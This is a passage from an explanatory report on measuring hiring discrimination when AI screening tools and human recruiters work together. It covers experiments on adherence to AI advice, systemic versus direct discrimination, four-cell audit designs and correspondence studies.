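An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found far lower adherence. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. The researchers first had members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs to "hire" or "lend to", and earned more if that person had done more sums or repaid more.

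The professionals saw each applicant's sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. A third had no AI, another third got grades from a "fair" AI that didn't use sex or nationality, and the rest got grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a plus or minus beside each applicant's sex.

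Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so they behaved as if they copied the AI in one pair out of ten and ignored it in the rest. They followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time.

The biased AI still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favored women. With the fair AI, that gap disappeared, and with the biased AI, it became a gap against women. The formula shows how an AI with a large bias can reverse a person's small bias even when the person rarely follows it. As an invented example, suppose the professionals alone favor women by 4 points, the AI favors men by 50, and the professionals follow the AI one time in ten (a = 0.1). The final gap is then 0.1 × 50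 − 0.9 × 4, or 1.4 points in favor of men.

The Commission's two summaries of this study are both true, though they sound different. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, and EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. The paper also concludes that people followed the biased AI more often when it agreed with their preferences. Its results are evidence against this, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices by the same amount whether they had the fair AI, the biased AI or no AI.

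Several differences could explain why adherence was about 80% in one experiment and 10% in the other. The professionals had money at stake and only six facts to compare, and the two people in a pair often differed on several of those facts. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to read five resumes, and the best four were equally good. The hospital's recruiter is experienced, like the professionals, but has a workload like the other group's, and neither experiment tested that combination.

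### Noticing the bias and correcting it

Reviewers can't deliberately correct a bias they haven't noticed. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) showed 260 German speakers eight applicants for each of two jobs. Each applicant had a score that participants could change. In one version, the scores depended only on experience and qualifications. In the other, applicants with Turkish names and photos scored 10 points lower than equally qualified German applicants.

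Participants who saw the biased scores changed them more, though the difference was small. The researchers added up the changes regardless of direction, so the total doesn't show whether participants gave the Turkish applicants back their 10 points. When asked directly, about 60% of this group said they had not noticed any bias. Those who changed the scores more were more likely to notice it, but it isn't clear whether editing led to noticing or the reverse.

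People with more negative attitudes toward Turks were less likely to notice the bias. If the same happens at work, the recruiters most inclined to discriminate are also the least likely to notice when software discriminates. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe a stronger version of this, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc called selective adherence in a 2023 study. People in that study relied more on an algorithm's negative verdict when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

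An older experiment suggests that the kind of model matters too. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) uses data collected in 2019, before employers used large language models. Participants read eight short biographies with the names removed and tried to pick, for example, the four paralegals. People working alone were 9 points better at recognizing female paralegals than male ones. The gap fell to 3 points with advice from a neural network and rose to 15 with advice from a simpler model based on word counts.

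Copying the network can't explain the first of these results, because the network's own gap was 11 points and any mixture of 9 and 11 would be at least 9, not 3. The paper's text describes the network as unbiased, but its table marks a significant gap in three of the six occupations. Random advice also shrank the gap for paralegals, to 7 points, and for teachers, from 10 to 3, so chance may have played a part, or any advice may have made people reconsider. But for surgeons, random advice more than doubled the gap in favor of men.

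The increase with the simpler model is easier to explain. Its gap for paralegals was 23 points, and people accepted 72% of its mistakes, compared with 63% of the network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found its choices easier to understand. The screen looked the same with both models, so an employer who switches models may change how often recruiters follow the AI without changing anything they can see.

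Wilson and colleagues list both studies, and one by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis (2024), among those with conflicting findings on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias.

### Recruiters and an AI on a real platform

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied working recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. At the start of each search, the software shows 100 recommended candidates, which the recruiter can look through or skip. The study covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025.

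Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women in the database were contacted by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. If recruiters had contacted only the AI's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations had a ratio of 0.81, and those who looked at them first had a ratio of 0.85. In the last group, the ratio was 0.79 for people the recruiters took from the AI's list and 0.88 for people they found by searching afterward.

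At first sight, the recruiters seem to have corrected an unbalanced list. They chose a more balanced group from it, then added more women by searching. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are fairer than either alone.

The part about "together" is weak, because the recruiters decided for themselves when to use the recommendations. The AI makes its list whether or not anyone looks at it, so the lists can show whether the two sets of jobs were alike. They were not. The ratio for the AI's top recommendations was 0.71 in the jobs where recruiters looked, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they didn't. The difference of 0.03 has nothing to do with how recruiters used the list, and it is most of the 0.04 by which recruiters with AI did better than recruiters without it. (The paper gives that last difference as 0.063 in one place, but its own figures give 0.041.)

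The ratio also doesn't measure discrimination the way a matched-pair test does, because it compares all women in the database with all men, whatever their occupation. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if every recruiter were fair. The search results hid each candidate's name, photo and sex, so although recruiters may have guessed the sex of some candidates from their work history, the study can't show that they meant to correct anything.

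Kaya and Bogers say overcorrection might explain some results by occupation. Recruiters contacted men in childcare at a higher rate than women, and women in executive management at a higher rate than men, as if to balance the two fields. But in nine of the ten fields with the largest share of men, they contacted men at a higher rate than women.

Copying the AI would have reduced the number of women contacted in Denmark, but would increase it in other places. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score 1,019 recorded and live interviews for tech jobs in the United States. The AI scored women and underrepresented racial minorities higher than the recruiters did. A shortlist based on its scores would have had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority candidates.

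These were real applicants who differed in many ways, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the recruiters were biased against women or that the AI was biased in their favor. The AI's scores predicted applicants' success in the job market a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did, which makes it less likely that the AI simply scored women too highly. Avery and colleagues had the recruiters and the AI score applicants independently, so their results show how much a shortlist could change if recruiters deferred to the tool, but not whether they would.

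### When the summary is fair and the reader is not

An AI that treats all groups alike can still change how much a recruiter discriminates, because its summaries leave out some information about applicants.

Suppose the recruiter believes, rightly or wrongly, that white applicants average 60 out of 100 in ability and Black applicants 56. A sensible estimate for one person combines that belief with the evidence in the file:

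estimate = w × (ability the file suggests) + (1 − w) × (group average)

The weight w is close to 1 if the file is very informative and close to 0 if it is nearly useless. Suppose Claire's and Keisha's files both suggest an ability of 70. With full resumes and w at 0.8, the recruiter puts Claire at 68 and Keisha at 67.2. If summaries replace the resumes and w drops to 0.5, the estimates become 65 and 63. The gap grows from 0.8 points to 2, even though the two summaries are identical. Economists call this statistical discrimination. It can happen only if the recruiter can see the name or some other sign of race.

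That calculation assumes that the recruiter would have read both resumes with equal care, which is doubtful when there are hundreds of applications. Birkelund argues in *Rational Laziness* that when employers have little time and many applicants, they may rely on automatic judgments, which can be expected to lead to discrimination. If the recruiter reads Claire's resume properly but only skims Keisha's, w is 0.8 for Claire and 0.5 for Keisha. The estimates are then 68 and 63, a gap of 5 points. Two summaries of the same length, each short enough to read in full, would reduce the gap to 2 points.

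The same summaries could therefore increase a careful recruiter's bias and reduce a careless one's. The effect also depends on the applicant. If both files suggested an ability of only 40, skimming would help Keisha, because the recruiter would give less weight to her weak resume.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's results fit the idea of uneven attention, since a better resume raised callbacks much more for white names than for Black ones. Researchers have tested the information argument indirectly by studying laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. One study found a wider racial gap in callbacks after such laws took effect. The experiments described above don't test either prediction for AI summaries, because none of them replaced a resume with a summary. Nghiem and colleagues did, but their readers were models and the summaries had no names. A direct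 test would give recruiters either the resume or the summary, with Claire's name on some copies and Keisha's on others, and compare the gap between the names for resumes with the gap for summaries.

### Recruiters' accounts of their own control

The 22 American recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed overwhelmingly said that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" But several also described routinely following the AI almost completely. One used an AI tool to filter applicants and saw no need to double-check the people it removed. Another said that an AI agent approved about 15% of applicants and that they could "almost blindly" move these to an interview. This recruiter still felt in control because the agent only did what it was told.

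Both recruiters could truthfully say that a person makes the final choice, but for applicants the AI removed, adherence was close to 100%. These accounts come from a small group of volunteers who all used generative AI, and the researchers didn't observe their choices. The accounts still show that a recruiter's feeling of control is poor evidence of low adherence.

The AI also influenced the standards recruiters used to judge applicants. Several recruiters had it write interview questions and scoring guides. One manager's team used an AI-written guide without checking it, and ranked candidates partly on a requirement that nobody had asked the candidates about. An error like this can disadvantage one group even when the AI makes no recommendation that a reviewer could reject.

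Some recruiters had stopped trusting resumes because so many applicants now polish them with AI. They said they relied more on gut feeling and on whether a person would suit the company's culture. In the formula above, distrusting the file lowers w, so any belief about the applicant's group gets more weight. This could happen even at an employer that doesn't use AI in hiring, if enough applicants use it.

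Deferring to the AI sometimes helped an applicant. One executive didn't want to hire a woman who already knew somebody on the team, but changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the woman and the woman did well on a test. The executive concluded it was important that ChatGPT was "not biased". Other recruiters also believed that AI would reduce bias, which gave them a reason to follow it more and check it less.

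### Thinking longer or reading the resume first

Two common suggestions are to give recruiters more time and to have them read the resume before they see the AI's summary or ranking. Both are sensible, but the evidence for them is indirect.

Kaya and Bogers argue that scrutiny makes recruiters fairer. When recruiters worked without the AI, the ratio of women to men was 0.69 among candidates they saw in the search results, 0.69 among those they clicked on and 0.81 among those they contacted. But recruiters contact people who fit the job, so the ratio could also have risen because the women in the search results fitted it better than the men. Nobody varied how long the recruiters spent on each candidate, which a test of scrutiny would require.

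More time may not lead to more checking, either. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2022 dissertation by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who found that experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with a better one. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Recruiters are likely to stop checking an AI that is usually right, even though its errors could still be biased.

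The order in which recruiters read things may matter. Avery and colleagues found that a candidate's answer to the first interview question influenced how recruiters scored the later answers. An AI's verdict at the top of the page could similarly influence how recruiters read a resume. Surati and her colleagues suggest requiring recruiters to explain their own reasoning before they see any AI-written text, but they didn't test this.

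The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did something similar. Before seeing any applicants, they stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They then largely ignored the AI. Stating their preferences first may be part of the reason, but there is no comparison group because every participant did this.

Reading the resume first would also protect applicants only from the AI's bias, not the recruiter's. Suppose it cut adherence from 0.8 to 0.3. If the AI's gap is 10 points and the recruiter is unbiased, the final gap would fall from 8 points to 3. If the AI is fair and the recruiter's own gap is 5 points, the final gap would rise from 1 point to 3.5.

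## Separating the AI's share of the gap from the human's

An employer that finds a racial gap in its interview invitations has to decide whether to change the software, the way recruiters work, or both. Testing the AI alone isn't enough to decide this, because recruiters may ignore its ratings. Nor is testing recruiters with identical files, because in practice the AI may give them different files for Claire and Keisha.

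Bohren and colleagues offer a way to measure both at once in a paper on systemic discrimination, published in its final form in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. They treat a process as a set of decision points. At each one, a decision maker receives a file about a person, makes a decision, and may change the file before the next decision maker sees it. In the hospital's case, the AI is one decision point and the recruiter is the next.

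### Two audits of one clinic

Bohren and colleagues use an example from medicine to explain the problem. A nurse asks a patient about their history of cancer and writes up the answers. A physician reads the file, talks briefly to the patient and decides whether to recommend screening for bowel cancer.

One economist audits the physician by recruiting comparable white and Black patients and randomly giving them prepared files and scripts, so that the physician sees the same information about both groups. The physician recommends screening slightly less often for the white patients, and the economist concludes that there is some discrimination against them.

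Another economist audits the whole visit. The patients follow the same scripts, but this time nurses write the files. The nurses describe the same family history in more serious terms when the patient is white. White patients now get slightly more recommendations than Black patients, and this economist concludes that there is some discrimination against Black patients.

Some invented numbers show how both can be right. Suppose the nurse describes a given history as serious for 80% of white patients and 50% of Black patients, and as mild for the rest. The physician then recommends screening at these rates:

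| Nurse's description | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 70% | 80% |
| Mild | 20% | 30% |

Black patients are 10 percentage points more likely to get a recommendation than white patients with the same description. Over the whole visit, the rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60% for white patients and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55% for Black patients. The physician seems to know that nurses understate Black patients' histories and compensates, but not by enough.

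A third economist goes further back, compares patients who turn out to have the same cancer status, and finds a much larger gap in favor of white patients. Black patients are less likely to know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer, because their families saw doctors less often, so even an unbiased nurse would have less to write down.

To adapt the first audit to hiring, a tester would show a recruiter the same AI summary under two names. To adapt the second, the tester would submit the same resume under two names and compare the invitations each receives. A test that starts from applicants' ability, like the third economist's, would also count any unfairness that shaped the resumes before applicants submitted them.

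### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

The definitions depend on where in the process the researcher starts. Bohren and colleagues call two people equally qualified if they are alike when they enter the part being studied, and they count only differences that arise after that. In a test of the AI and the recruiter, two applicants are equally qualified if they have the same resume.

Write A(g, s) for how a decision maker treats a person from group g whose file is s. There is direct discrimination if, for some file, the treatment depends on the group:

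A(w, s) ≠ A(b, s)

The other two definitions need an average. Let R(x, y) be the share of people who get a yes when their files are the ones that group x receives and the decision maker treats them as members of group y. (This notation is simpler than the paper's.) Total discrimination is the whole gap between equally qualified people:

total = R(w, w) − R(b, b)

Systemic discrimination is the part due to the files. To isolate it, the researcher keeps the final decision maker's treatment fixed and changes only the files:

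systemic = R(w, w) − R(b, w), or R(w, b) − R(b, b)

The rest of the total is the average direct discrimination. In the clinic, R(b, w) is the rate for Black patients' files if the physician treated them as white patients' files, which is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45%. Systemic discrimination is 60 − 45 = 15 points against Black patients, direct discrimination is 10 points against white patients, and the total is 5 points against Black patients. The other version of the formula also gives 15, because the physician adds the same 10 points whatever the nurse wrote. The two versions give different results when the decision maker's bias depends on the file.

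The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) makes a similar distinction. It uses "ex-ante discrimination" for what Bohren and colleagues call total discrimination, and describes the systemic part as the difference between total and expected direct discrimination.

Differences between files cause systemic discrimination only if the decision maker responds to them. If the recruiter invites "strong" and "good" matches alike, the systemic discrimination is zero, even if the AI gave Keisha the lower label.

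A biased file can also harm an applicant by leaving out information, even if it doesn't make them look worse. A recruiter who knew that the AI took a point off Keisha's score could add it back, but if the summary leaves out her payroll certificate, the recruiter can find it only by going back to the resume.

An experiment in the appendix of the October 2024 draft tests what happens when one group's files are less informative. In it, 199 people acted as recruiters, each choosing between two online workers after seeing their sex and their scores on a task. Another 501 people acted as hiring managers. Each considered one worker and saw that worker's score only if a recruiter had picked that worker. Men and women had performed equally well, but recruiters picked men 28 percentage points more often, so managers were missing scores for women more often than for men.

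Among workers with high scores, managers hired men 24 points more often than women. Bohren and colleagues attribute 15 of those points to the managers' own discrimination and 9 to the missing information. Among workers with low scores, the total gap was 3 points, and the missing information seemed to help women by 4 points, though that could be due to chance. A vague AI summary might likewise hurt Keisha most when her resume is strong.

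### The iterated audit

An iterated audit measures discrimination at each decision point and how one decision affects the next. Both are needed to calculate the total gap. In the invented clinic, the nurse uses serious language 30 points more often for white patients, and serious language raises the physician's recommendation rate by 50 points. The nurse's language therefore creates a 15-point gap (30 × 0.5) in favor of white patients. The physician favors Black patients by 10 points, which reduces the total gap to 5 points. Subtracting the physician's 10 points directly from the nurse's 30 would wrongly give 20.

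Bohren and colleagues describe two versions. In the constructive version, the researcher lists the possible results of the earlier decision, then measures how often each group gets each result and how the later decision maker responds to it. The clinic calculation follows this method. The method would suit software like Greenhouse's, which puts every applicant into one of four categories.

They used the constructive version to study how discrimination in a first job application affects the second. They sent invented resumes to car-parts and car-sales companies, choosing that industry because Kline and colleagues had found large racial gaps there. Among applicants with no work experience, 25.6% of those with white names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the rates were 31% and 27%.

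A researcher who tested only experienced applicants would find a gap of 4 points, but Black applicants also have a harder time getting the experience. Bohren and colleagues counted a median of eight suitable openings per area and surveyed 107 hiring managers, who said that about 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. If each person applied for eight jobs and the results were independent, these figures imply that about 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants would get a first job. Bohren and colleagues estimate that in an area with the median number of openings, nearly half of the total discrimination in the second round is systemic. The systemic share is smaller where there are very few jobs or so many that almost everyone finds one.

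The constructive version is impractical for AI summaries because no one can list every possible summary and measure how recruiters respond to each. In the experimental version, the researcher produces files of the kind each group would receive and gives them to real decision makers. This measures the overall effect of the files but doesn't show which words caused it.

### Letters from ChatGPT, read by 296 hiring managers

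Bohren and colleagues demonstrated the experimental version with recommendation letters. Real letters describe people with different achievements, so it's hard to tell whether a warmer letter reflects bias or a better candidate. The researchers had ChatGPT write the letters instead. An earlier study by Yixin Wan and colleagues found that language models reproduce the differences in human letters. According to Scientific American, ChatGPT in that study tended to use nouns such as "expert" and "integrity" for men, and was more likely to call women a "beauty" or a "delight".

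The model stood in for human letter writers, but the experiment is also relevant to hiring software because it directly tests how AI-written text affects its readers.

The four invented applicants were a man and a woman with degrees in mechanical engineering and a man and a woman with degrees in computer science. The man and woman in each pair had the same education and the same three previous jobs. ChatGPT wrote one letter of about 300 words for each applicant. The researchers checked that the men's letters were more formal, more positive and more agentic, then asked ChatGPT for more letters with similar sentiment and types of words until they had 25 per applicant. One of the men's letters said that Matthew "independently spearheaded projects", while one of the women's said that Emily "reliably developed and maintained software applications".

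They combined the resumes and letters into three sets:

| Set | Name the manager sees | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man's | ChatGPT's letter for the man |
| B | Woman's | ChatGPT's letter for the man, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | Woman's | ChatGPT's letter for the woman |

Sets A and B differ only in the applicant's apparent sex, as in a correspondence study. Sets B and C both have women's names and differ in the letter. Comparing A with C gives the total effect.

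The researchers used a recruitment agency to find 296 managers who were hiring at the time and had previously hired for technical jobs that require recommendation letters. Each manager read the materials of four randomly chosen applicants, rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to recommend each one for the next stage, and gave the hourly wage they would expect to pay. The researchers used incentivized resume rating, which gave the managers a reason to answer carefully.

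The October 2024 draft reports the gaps as percentages of a standard deviation. It calls the gap between A and B small and insignificant without giving a figure, so the last row of the table is the difference between the other two.

| Comparison | What changes | Gap in hiring likelihood | Gap in wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Name and letter | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| B and C | Letter only | 26.6% | 42.7% |
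| A and B (implied) | Name only | 2.0% | −11.3% |

Managers made hypothetical wage offers that were 21% higher per hour for the men with men's letters than for the women with women's letters. Nearly all of the gap in hiring likelihood came from the letters. For wages, the letters accounted for more than the whole gap, because managers offered women slightly more than men when the letter was the same. A correspondence study that held the letter fixed would have found no significant discrimination.

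### What in the letters made the difference?

The researchers tested whether traits that earlier studies of letters had focused on could explain the difference between sets A and C. They scored each letter for language about ability, leadership, standing out from others and agency. These scores didn't account for the gap, and women were still half a point lower on the ten-point scale and $12.80 lower in hourly wage after the researchers adjusted for all four. None of the four traits had a significant effect, and the whole model explained only about 3% of the variation in either outcome.

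A researcher who relied on those scores could therefore have concluded that the wording of the letters didn't matter, even though changing the letters changed the outcome considerably. Testers who score AI summaries for positivity or agency, as several of the name-swap studies do, could make the same mistake, because a small gap in the scores doesn't guarantee a small effect on the recruiter.

The traits may also have explained so little because all 100 letters were modeled on four originals, two for men and two for women. If one of the men's originals happened to be unusually persuasive for reasons unrelated to sex, the letters based on it may have been more persuasive too. ChatGPT might have written an equally persuasive letter for Emily on another run. To rule out chance, the researchers would need to generate many independent letters for each applicant and compare two batches written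 for the same man.

The experiment is strong evidence that AI text can change how managers judge an applicant even when they have the full resume. It is weaker evidence of how large a gap ChatGPT would typically cause. A recommendation letter is also meant to persuade, so a four-sentence resume summary could well have less influence.

### Four cells instead of three

The letter experiment never paired a man's name with a letter that ChatGPT wrote for a woman. Adding that combination, which Bohren and colleagues did not test, gives a four-cell design. A version for race would independently vary the name the AI receives and the name the recruiter sees.

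A tester runs each resume through the AI twice, once with a white name and once with a Black name, and saves both outputs. The tester then puts each name on each output, which makes four versions, and shows each recruiter only one version of a given resume. In the invented results below, W stands for a white name and B for a Black name. The first letter is the name given to the AI, and the second is the name shown to the recruiter.

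| | Recruiter sees a white name | Recruiter sees a Black name |
|---|---|---|
| AI received a white name | WW: 30% invited | WB: 27% invited |
| AI received a Black name | BW: 25% invited | BB: 18% invited |

Claire's usual situation is WW and Keisha's is BB, so the total gap is 12 points. We can get from WW to BB in two ways by changing one name at a time.

With the same data, whether the AI or the recruiter accounts for more of the gap depends on which name is changed first. First changing the name the recruiter sees lowers the rate from 30% to 27%, and then changing the name the AI sees lowers it to 18%, so the recruiter accounts for 3 points and the AI for 9. In the opposite order, changing the name the AI sees lowers the rate from 30% to 25%, and then changing the name the recruiter sees lowers it to 18%, so the AI accounts for 5 points and the recruiter for 7.

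The reason is an interaction between the two names:

(BW − BB) − (WW − WB) = 7 − 3 = 4 points

The recruiter discriminates by 3 points when the AI's output was produced for a white name and by 7 when it was produced for a Black name. Perhaps a strong summary leaves the recruiter little doubt, while a lukewarm one leads them to give Claire the benefit of the doubt but not Keisha, which would be a form of selective following. The extra 4 points arise only when the AI and the recruiter both see a Black name, so they are due to both jointly.

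Bohren and colleagues, whose formulas allow either split, also suggest averaging the two. Here the average is 7 points for the AI and 5 for the recruiter. That is a reasonable summary if one number is needed, but an employer choosing a remedy is better off asking what each remedy would do.

If the vendor fixes the AI so that everyone gets the output that white names get now, the rates become 30% and 27%, and the gap falls from 12 points to 3. If the hospital instead hides names from the recruiter, and the recruiter then treats everyone as they now treat applicants with white names, the rates become 30% and 25%, and the gap falls to 5. Used alone, the remedies remove 9 and 7 points. These add up to 16, more than the whole gap, because both figures include the 4 points that occur only when both biases are present.

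With only three cells, the tester can split the gap in only one way. Without BW, the hospital would attribute 9 points to the AI and 3 to the recruiter. Hiding names from the recruiter would remove more than half of the gap, but the hospital might reasonably conclude from this split that it would do little.

The letter experiment has the same limitation. Its three sets correspond to WW, WB and BB, with men in place of white applicants and women in place of Black ones. They show that a letter written for a woman hurts a woman, but not whether it would hurt a man. If managers rated Matthew just as highly with Emily's letter as with his own, the other split would assign the whole gap to the managers, because they would be penalizing a weaker letter only when it described a woman. If the letter hurt both equally, the original conclusion would hold.

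Measuring the interaction takes a lot of data. If each recruiter judged one application, about 200 applications per cell would give an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point gap between WW and BB. Detecting the 4-point interaction would take about 3,600 per cell, or more than 14,000 altogether. A smaller study could still estimate how far each remedy would reduce the gap, but it might not show whether the two splits really differ.

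### When the AI's output gives away the name

The design assumes that the tester can change the name the recruiter sees without changing anything else. This is easy with a score, but a summary may contain pronouns or mention a club or college that suggests the applicant's race. If the AI mentions such details more often when given a Black name, the recruiter in the BW cell sees a white name above a text that suggests a Black applicant. Some of the recruiter's own reaction to race then counts as part of the AI's share.

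The tester can show the summaries without names to a separate group of readers and ask them to guess each applicant's race or sex. If their guesses are no better than chance, the remaining details probably reveal little about either. This check is better than removing those details, which would change the AI output the tester wants to measure.

### When readers discount what they read

Recruiters who suspect that an AI is biased may correct for it, as the physician did. The results of the experimental version of the iterated audit include this correction, as long as the recruiters in the test know as much about the AI as they would at work. If they think a colleague wrote the summary, for example, they may trust it more or less than if they knew it came from an AI.

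Knowing about a bias doesn't seem enough to make people correct it. In a 2023 draft, Bohren and colleagues reported an experiment in which hiring managers rated applicants whose work histories reflected racial discrimination by earlier employers. The researchers told the managers about this discrimination beforehand, but the managers still rated the Black applicants about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, almost entirely because of the difference in experience.

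In another experiment from the same draft, participants predicted how well workers had done on a set of tasks. They knew that the researchers had assigned the workers to groups at random and that the performance signal was biased against one group. Participants who saw the biased signal corrected for part of the bias. Those who saw only these participants' assessments made no significant correction, apparently because they assumed the earlier assessors had already corrected for the bias. A recruiter could likewise assume that a vendor that advertises its bias audits has already corrected for bias.

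When people correct for a bias, fixing its source can create a new gap. Suppose the clinic's nurses start describing 80% of Black patients' histories as serious, the same as for white patients, but the physician keeps compensating. The screening rate for Black patients would rise from 55% to 70%, while the rate for white patients would stay at 60%. The four cells show how recruiters behave with the current AI, so the hospital would need to test again after changing the AI.

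### When applicants compete for places

Bohren and colleagues' model leaves out interactions between workers, but in a ranking each applicant's place depends on the others. If the AI takes a point off every Black applicant's score, a Black applicant loses many places when nearly all the others are white and none when they are all Black. A tester who changes every name in the pool at once could therefore find no effect. It makes more sense to change one applicant's name at a time in a realistic pool, though the result will apply only to pools of a similar makeup.

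A ranking also limits how much the recruiter can discriminate. Suppose the recruiter opens only the top 30 resumes, and the AI puts Claire's among them 60% of the time and Keisha's 40% of the time. Of the resumes they open, the recruiter invites 50% of applicants with white names and 40% of those with Black names. The four rates are then WW 30%, WB 24%, BW 20% and BB 16%. The recruiter's share is 6 points with the ranking for white names and 4 points with the ranking for Black names. The recruiter is equally biased in both cases, but opens fewer resumes in the second. If the hospital fixed the ranking, the recruiter's bias would deprive Black applicants of more interviews than before.

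### When the average hides the effect

These shares are averages over many resumes, so they don't capture symmetric instability. The AI's share of the gap can be zero even if the name given to the AI greatly changes each applicant's chance of an interview, because the increases and decreases can cancel out.

The tester has to calculate the AI's effect separately for each resume, using several summaries per name and enough recruiters to judge them. A second batch of summaries under the same name provides the baseline, as in any name-swap test.

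## What an outsider can detect by sending matched applications

Without the hospital's help, a researcher, journalist or regulator can still send matched applications from invented people and count the callbacks, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did by fax. They can't run the four-cell design, which a hospital can use to separate the AI's share of a gap from the recruiter's, because they can't change what the recruiter sees.

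The gap in callbacks reflects the hospital's whole screening process, including the AI, because each application goes through the real parser, criteria, AI and recruiter and competes with that week's real applicants. But the outsider can't tell where in the process the gap arose.

### Three explanations for one gap

Suppose the hospital calls back 6.0% of applicants with white names and 4.8% of those with Black names. Any of these processes would produce those rates:

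| Process | AI shortlists (white, Black) | Recruiter calls back from the shortlist (white, Black) | Callbacks (white, Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20%, 16% | 30%, 30% | 6.0%, 4.8% |
| B | 20%, 20% | 30%, 24% | 6.0%, 4.8% |
| C | 16%, 20% | 37.5%, 24% | 6.0%, 4.8% |

Replacing the AI with one that shortlists 20% of both groups would close the gap in process A and change nothing in process B. In process C it would widen the gap, because the current AI favors Black applicants, which partly offsets the recruiter's bias against them.

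The timing of a reply gives some indication of whether software or a person rejected an applicant. A rejection two minutes after the application probably came from software, but employers can delay their messages, and many never reply.

Opposite biases can also cancel completely. Suppose the AI shortlists 16% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and the recruiter then calls back 30% of the shortlisted white applicants and 24% of the shortlisted Black applicants. In total, 4.8% of each group gets a callback, so a correspondence study would find no difference. This could happen, since most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favored Black names, while the employers in Kline and colleagues' study favored white ones.

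Biases can also cancel out across employers, as they did for men and women in Kline and colleagues' study. This is less likely when the employers share a vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani and Bana, 2026) examines that situation with real applicants' records.

### How the recruiter's step hides the AI's gap

Even when the second step doesn't cancel out a gap at the first, it makes that gap harder to detect. In process A, for example, the recruiter is fair and the AI causes the whole gap. How many pairs would an outsider have to send to have an 80% chance of detecting it?

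The sample-size formula for matched pairs uses the gap, d, and the share of pairs with different outcomes, p. For callbacks, d is 0.012. If the outcomes within a pair are independent, the hospital calls only Claire in 0.060 × 0.952 of pairs and only Keisha in 0.048 × 0.940, so p is 0.102. The formula then gives about 5,600 pairs, or 11,200 applications.

Someone who could see the shortlist would need far fewer pairs. At that stage, d is 0.04 and p is 0.20 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.80 = 0.296, which gives about 1,450 pairs. The recruiter's decisions add no bias, but they shrink the gap to three-tenths of its size, and the number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. The decisions also reduce the share of pairs with different outcomes, which lowers the number needed, but not by enough to offset the smaller gap.

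The outsider needs more matched pairs to detect the same AI bias when the recruiter is more selective. If the recruiter called back 10% of the shortlist instead of 30%, the callback rates would be 2.0% and 1.6%, and the outsider would need about 17,300 pairs.

In practice, the two outcomes in a pair are rarely independent. For instance, if the hospital fills the job before anyone reads either application, neither applicant gets a call. Shared outcomes like this usually reduce the number of pairs needed, but an outsider can't know by how much before starting.

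### Before and after a change

An outsider can learn more by testing the same employers twice, before and after something changes inside them. The model for this is Agan and Starr's 2018 study, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, which examined laws that forbid employers to ask about criminal records on application forms. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, mostly chain stores and restaurants. They sent some before the laws took effect in 2015 and some afterward. Where possible, they sent each store a pair of applications in each period, one with a white name and one with a Black name.

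A plain before-and-after comparison would mix up the law with the season and the state of the economy. But more than 60% of the applications sent before the laws went to stores whose forms didn't ask about criminal records, so the law changed nothing there. Agan and Starr used those stores to measure what would have happened anyway. Their 2016 draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, gives the raw gaps in favor of white names, in percentage points:

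| Stores | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the question | 0.7 | 4.0 | +3.2 |
| Form unaffected by the law | 2.7 | 2.2 | −0.5 |

The estimated effect of the law is 3.7 points, the difference between the two changes, which were calculated from unrounded figures. In the published version, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the law at the affected employers, and 43% more afterward. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* gives the same results as gaps of 0.8 and 4.4 points. Agan and Starr think employers who could no longer see criminal records relied on an exaggerated idea of how many Black applicants had them.

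With all the stores pooled, the gap grew only from 2.1 to 2.8 points. A researcher who didn't know which stores had removed the question would have missed most of the effect.

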